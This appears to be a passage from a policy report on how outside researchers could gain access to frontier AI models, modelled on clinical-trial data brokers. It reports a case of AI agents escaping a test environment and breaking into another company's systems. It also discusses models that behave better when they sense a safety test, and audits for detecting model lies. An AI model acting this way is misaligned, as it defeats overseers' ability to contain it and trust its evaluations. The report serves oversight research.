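Several governments have created institutes to test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers, and in 2025 the government directed it to focus on national security. Both institutes are publicly funded, so they do not need companies' money, but they do need companies' cooperation because neither has a general legal right to enter a company and examine its models.

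The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act of 2024 requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including by testing how they respond to deliberate attacks. The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply. Those that sign it promise to give independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources, including access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. The code does not define "appropriate", so Charnock and colleagues tried to match their three levels to its wording. Signatories can still choose their evaluators, so the code does not give academics a right to apply for access.

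Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request the access this requires. The Act set this power to begin in August 2026. It is meant for checking compliance and investigating serious risks, but it does not depend on the company volunteering access.

Most of the federal arrangements in the United States are promises. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out a licensing requirement, but the same month the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concluded that the result was licensing in practice.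 The framework gives access to officials, not to researchers who could publish what they find.

In September, companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic cited the accord when it announced its new access for METR. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

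An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not give outsiders access to models for testing.

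| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law in force | The European Commission and experts it appoints |
| EU code of practice | Promise by the companies that sign | Independent evaluators |
| Illinois audit law | Signed, with audits due from 2028 | Independent auditors |
| US framework for early access | Voluntary, but backed by export controls | The federal government |
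| White House accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by December 31 | Outside auditors |

None of these arrangements gives ordinary researchers the right to propose their own study and have someone other than the company decide whether it goes ahead. Auditors may well find serious problems, but they work for a particular company and with a set purpose. They are unlikely to pursue the kind of new questions that led most researchers to request trial data.

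No worldwide body has its own access to frontier models. The national institutes belong to an international network, which first met in November 2024, but they get models through their own governments' arrangements. The European Commission comes closest, because it acts for 27 countries and its power comes from a law. Outside the EU, access depends on national governments and the companies. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving third parties access.

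## What a broker for AI models could take from trial data

Researchers have proposed several kinds of broker between AI companies and the people who want to study their models. These researchers agree that outsiders need more access, but they disagree about who should make the final decision.

### Proposals for a third party

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager asked companies to build research interfaces. They also gave a principle for using them, "minimal sufficient access", which means giving each project only the access it needs to answer its question.

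The next year, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) suggested handing part of the decision to outsiders. They wrote that companies' terms of service banned much of the testing that reveals serious flaws, and that some companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or any chance to appeal. They wanted companies to promise not to sue or suspend people doing good-faith safety research, and to let trusted universities or non-profits approve their accounts. Each organisation would be responsible for any misuse by the researchers it approved. These organisations would act as brokers only for models that the public could already use.

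Longpre and colleagues also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped researchers get into its access programmes, while people without connections might never hear back. The impression came from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it does not show how common the problem was.

The fullest proposal came from Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), who studied six AI companies with support from the Mozilla Foundation. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, they recommended that an independent body decide who gets privileged access, including access to unreleased models and internal documents. This body could be an existing public one or an organisation funded by the industry. They contrast it with a review board that Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford proposed in 2022. Researchers would send the board their goals, the access they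 wanted and an ethics statement, but the company could still reject a project that the board had recommended. That would have given the board less power than Vivli's panel, whereas the power of Harrington and Vermeulen's body would be closer to Yale's.

Later work has focused more on providing access safely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports wide academic agreement that secure systems can allow deeper outside scrutiny with limited risk. It also notes a gap between the systems that are possible and those that companies use.

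These proposals borrow mainly from social media and computer security. *Beyond Release* (2025) comes closer to medicine, because it mentions the Five Safes, the framework Vivli uses, as a way to manage researchers' access to data. The step-by-step application of the trial brokers' procedures to an AI model below is this report's own extrapolation.

### A request to study one model

Suppose a university researcher suspects that a company's newest model behaves better on tasks that look like safety tests than on tasks that look real. She wants to record the model's activations on both kinds of task, find a pattern that distinguishes them, then suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse on the tests. Query access is not enough, because she has to read and change values inside the model. She applies to an international institute that handles requests for several companies' models. No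 such institute exists yet.

A researcher first has to know which models she can request. Outsiders can check most listed trials against public registries, but an AI company may use a model internally for months before announcing it. The broker would therefore need an inventory from each company, and would have to tell researchers at least that each model exists. Without an inventory, the broker could miss an important model, as Yale missed Medtronic's misfiled records.

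Her proposal goes to a panel that does not see her name, as at Yale. This would reduce the favouritism that Longpre and colleagues suspected and make it harder for the company to recognise a critic. But someone must check who she is and whether she has ties to a rival developer or a hostile government. Separate security staff could do this without any say over her science. *Beyond Release* warns that choosing people from a few priority fields can exclude contributions nobody foresaw, so the staff should not insist on a conventional background.

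The panel must also decide how deep her access needs to be. Yale's reviewers face a simpler version of this question when they ask whether summary results would be enough. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied this question for AI in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit, varying each network's size, how much of the audited model it could see and how many queries it could make.

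| Audit | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Estimating how differently a model treats two groups | More queries and a larger auditing network |
| Detecting a company that reports the model's answer to a different input | Seeing the model's internal layers |
| Detecting lies by four language models | Seeing one internal layer, with modest gains from more queries and a larger network |

Seeing more layers did not always help the auditor recognise unfamiliar kinds of lies. The first two audits used small models built for the experiment, so a panel can't use these results to decide exactly what access to grant to a frontier model. The results do suggest that a panel could sometimes offer an applicant more queries instead of deeper access. More queries would not be enough for this researcher, because her experiment requires changing the model's internals, which RUSI treats as the most dangerous kind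 of access in its matrix of risks.

The company then has a fixed time to comment, again without seeing her name. On Vivli, a data owner can hold up a project by answering late. An AI company would gain more from such delays, since each week brings the model closer to being replaced. If the company misses the deadline, the institute should decide without the company's comments.

The company could object that the experiment would create a specific danger, or propose a safer experiment that would answer the same question. It could not object, as data owners on Vivli can, that the project lacks scientific merit or competes with its own plans. The institute would publish the objection and its ruling, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

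Once the institute approves the project, her university signs a standard contract with it, as universities do with Yale and Vivli. Signing would also settle whether the university permits the work, which Lavinda found can remain unresolved after access is awarded. The contract would need some new terms. It must override the company's ordinary terms of service, or the company might suspend her account for running the experiment that the panel approved. It must also name an exact version of the model. Hurel and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours, much like Vivli's 24-hour rule for safety concerns.

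She would also have to promise not to use what she learned to help a rival. The promise would be hard to enforce. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work with several companies could pass on know-how without meaning to.

### A secure environment for a model that can act

With a frontier model, the main dangers are theft and misuse. Privacy matters mostly when researchers want records of users' conversations with it.

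This affects where the work should take place. If the institute put several companies' models in one environment, as Vivli does with trial data, a single break-in could expose all of these companies' most valuable property. It would be safer to leave each model on its owner's computers and send the researcher's code there. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a procedure for this from OpenMined, a group that develops tools for analysing private data:

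1. The researcher gets access to a mock model and mock data.
2. She writes her code and tries it out on them.
3. The company runs the code on the real model and data.
4. She downloads the results.

This works well for an experiment with a fixed plan, but she does not know in advance which pattern she is looking for. She would also need live sessions with the real model, through a restricted interface or at a terminal in the company's offices.

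Either way, the company controls what she is studying. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that it might give researchers a slightly different model than the public gets. This could happen by accident, as the error in Facebook's data did. The institute could check by sending both versions the same queries and comparing the answers, but before release there would be no public version. Secure enclaves, sealed-off areas of a computer, might eventually let outsiders run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. For now, according to Charnock and colleagues, they require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and privacy-preserving tools in general need to become more efficient for very large computations.

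Biologists face a similar problem with data that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends isolated computers with no inbound internet connection, strict identity checks, limits on what software users can install, and continuous monitoring. It also recommends barring users from exporting the parameters of any model they trained on the most hazardous data. An AI institute could start from these rules, which address misuse more directly than Vivli's do.

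But the institute would have to contain the model as well as the researcher. Unlike a patient's record, a model that can write and run programs may do things that nobody planned. Goyal and colleagues recount how, in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A researcher who changes a model's internals could weaken its safeguards and make such behaviour more likely. The institute's computing environment should therefore block outgoing connections, keep real passwords away from the model, record what the model does, and let staff stop an experiment immediately.

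These limits would make this study harder. She is trying to measure how the model's behaviour differs between tests and real work, and a more isolated environment would make her "real" tasks less like real work.

### Checking the results and publishing them

Vivli's checks on results mainly protect patients. A reviewer of AI results would look for other things, such as the model's parameters, dangerous technical instructions, working methods for bypassing safeguards, and transcripts long enough to train a copy of the model.

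The researcher's charts and averages should pass review easily. Her description of the pattern she suppressed is harder to judge, because an attacker could use it to change the model's behaviour. But the attacker would need access to the model's internals, and other scientists need the description to check her work, so the reviewer should probably release it. The institute's staff should make this decision, since the company might be tempted to call an embarrassing result a security risk.

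She then sends the company her manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a journal, as Vivli requires. If she has found a serious flaw, the company may need more time to fix it, so the contract could allow a longer delay with a fixed end date. If the company wants passages removed, it should have to justify each redaction, and the institute should decide. This follows the European Medicines Agency's approach to redactions rather than Vivli's.

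The only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach was far more restricted. Three researchers from METR had six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An investigation like this can begin much sooner than a project that needs a panel's approval, which matters after an accident, but it can be just as fast without giving the company control over what the investigators publish.

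### Models that change within months

A locked trial dataset doesn't change while a researcher waits for it, but AI companies replace their models within months. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in November. If a request for Mythos 5 had taken as long as Vivli aims for, a researcher who applied on release day would have gained access between August and November, perhaps just as Mythos 5.2 came out.

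| | Time |
|---|---|
| Yale's targets | 30 days to decide, then 30 days to supply the data after the contract is signed |
| Vivli's target, from request to data | 2 to 5 months |
| ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com's average wait in 2019 | 139 days |
| The Rennes group's median wait for data from trial sponsors | 253 days |
| OpenAI's stated time to process requests for research credits in 2024 | 4 to 6 weeks |
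| From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 | About 5 months |
| Outside evaluators' access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release | About 1 week |

OpenAI's figure comes from Harrington and Vermeulen, who add that unsuccessful applicants received no reply.

Late access can still be useful. Research on how a model represents a lie, for example, may not require the newest model, and the finding may hold for later ones. But other researchers need the old version to repeat the work. Bucknall and Trager asked companies to keep a model available to researchers after releasing newer ones. This would take money and computing power, so a contract could require the company to keep the version available for a fixed period after the results appear.

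Yale's agreements last a year and can be renewed. Access to AI models is less dependable. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviewed the published terms of access programmes that African AI projects had used, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. None offered long-term access that renewed automatically. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend ongoing access for some work, such as monitoring. For frontier models, approving a research question for a series of models would make more sense than approving one model for a year. The researcher in the example could then repeat her experiment on each new version after a short safety check.

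This would also help with pre-release testing, for which the trial brokers offer little guidance because companies usually share trial data only after regulators have approved the drug. Outside scrutiny of an AI model is most useful before release, while the company can still fix the model or hold it back. Even then it can come too late, because agents can do harm during testing, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face.

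Some evaluators get a week to test a new model before its release, which is too short for a panel to review and approve a new proposal. The panel could instead approve teams and experiments months earlier, so they would be ready when the model arrived. Some tests would need changes for the new model, and the company might still alter the model before release. Proposals for research on models already in use could still go through the ordinary process.

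### Scarce computing power and company staff

Once a platform has prepared a trial's data, it can usually give another research team access at little extra cost. This helps explain how Yale could approve nearly every request. A frontier model needs expensive computers, and those running one team's experiment are not available to another. An AI institute would therefore have to rank proposals, as observatories do for telescope time, and reject some good ones. Its panel would have much more influence over what researchers study than Yale's reviewers have had.

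The institute could save computing power by directing some applicants to older models or models with public parameters. Goyal and colleagues used four public models in their study of lies, the largest with 72 billion parameters. But applicants studying behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems would still need access to a frontier model.

Someone also has to pay, and donors can limit what an independent panel is able to approve. Through the National AI Research Resource pilot, a US government programme, researchers apply to the National Science Foundation for computing power and access to models. A public body chooses the researchers, but companies decide what to donate. In 2024, according to Harrington and Vermeulen, OpenAI offered up to $1.25 million in credits, $1 million of which was for research on safety, evaluations and effects on society. Anthropic offered access for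 ten researchers working on climate change, but excluded research on its model Claude, including evaluations.

Some experiments would also take up the time of the company's engineers. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may not have people with the right experience, or that those people may be too busy. They suggest appointing a liaison to coordinate each evaluation, as companies in other industries do. The institute would also need its own engineers to help applicants, as the National Cancer Institute needed programmers.

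A fee on all large developers, based on their size, could pay for the institute's staff and computing power. The fee should not increase with the number of requests for a company's models. Otherwise, companies could save money by discouraging researchers from applying.

### Researchers and models in different countries

If the researcher lives outside the company's country, a government may stop her project even if both the panel and the company approve it, as the US order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. Vivli already faces a milder version of this problem under US rules on sensitive personal data. Frontier models raise further concerns about cyberattacks, weapons and technological rivalry.

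Putting the institute in a neutral country would not remove these limits. Amro Awad, an engineer at the University of Oxford, said in 2026 that Britain hosts a lot of computing infrastructure, but that foreign cloud companies own and operate most of it. If those companies or their governments restricted access, the servers could become unusable.

In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue for international rules. They say a careless decision about access in one country can create risks everywhere, and countries with different rules can undermine one another. They suggest that bodies such as the United Nations could help governments agree, but place discussions of shared commitments at least three years away.

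A network of national institutes would be easier to set up than a single international one. The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada accept each other's reviews of trial documents while keeping their own powers. AI institutes could similarly accept each other's scientific reviews and security checks, so that a researcher would not have to start again in every country. Governments could still refuse access to researchers, and those from countries outside the network might have no way to apply. Much of the power would remain with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

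Security agencies might also want to keep some findings secret. The institute could not always prevent this, but its rules could require it to announce that it had withheld a result. The academics who ran Social Science One had a similar duty.

### The companies' case for the final say

Some patients may lose their privacy if Yale approves the wrong person, but the consequences could be much worse if an AI institute gave the wrong person a chance to copy a frontier model. Kembery and colleagues explain that once people can download a model, it can spread around the world and nobody can take it back. The company may also know of security weaknesses that it cannot safely describe to a panel. A panel that deals mostly with researchers could easily come to underestimate such dangers.

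AI companies already limit access to their most capable models, arguing that restrictions help them manage tools that people could use for both good and harm. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, only to selected "trusted" users, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026).

A veto could also persuade more companies to take part. On ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, the few sponsors with a commercial veto did not use it in the early years. Vivli lets every data owner refuse requests, and it has attracted far more owners than Yale. If companies would join only with a veto, researchers would be better off accepting it than having no broker.

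### The case for an outside decision

These are good reasons to let a company raise concerns, but they do not show that it should decide who gets access. A company can cite security when refusing almost any request, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the danger is real. Harrington and Vermeulen concluded that control over access lets companies favour research that fits their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. Kembery and colleagues add that companies may lack the incentive to handle access responsibly when doing so conflicts with their duties to shareholders.

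Company control can also discourage researchers from proposing some studies. Longpre and colleagues write that uncertainty about how companies will respond gives researchers an incentive to study less serious problems. A public list of refusals, like Vivli's, would not show the studies that were never proposed.

Yale's experience supports having someone other than the drug company judge scientific merit, since Yale has reported no known privacy breaches or commercial misuse. It is weaker evidence for taking security decisions away from an AI company, because patient records can't cause the same kind of harm as an AI model can.

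The institute's panel could therefore judge the science, while a small group of experts with security clearance would hear the company's concerns in private and decide whether the experiment was safe enough, or how to make it safer. If the company detected an attack, it could suspend access immediately, but would have to justify the suspension to the same experts within a few days.

Companies might not agree to this voluntarily. Harrington and Vermeulen reported in 2024 that Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, had been unable to test models before release, despite companies' promises. They suggested that a law might have to require companies to give access to state institutes and authorised outside researchers, and cited Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act as an example to follow. That scheme's slow start, however, shows that a legal right does not guarantee access.

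A legal duty would need an institute that already knew how to handle requests. A voluntary scheme with a few willing companies could develop the procedures and show which security fears were justified. The scheme could also delay such a law, as the drug industry's 2013 principles may have delayed the European Medicines Agency's release of patient-level data.
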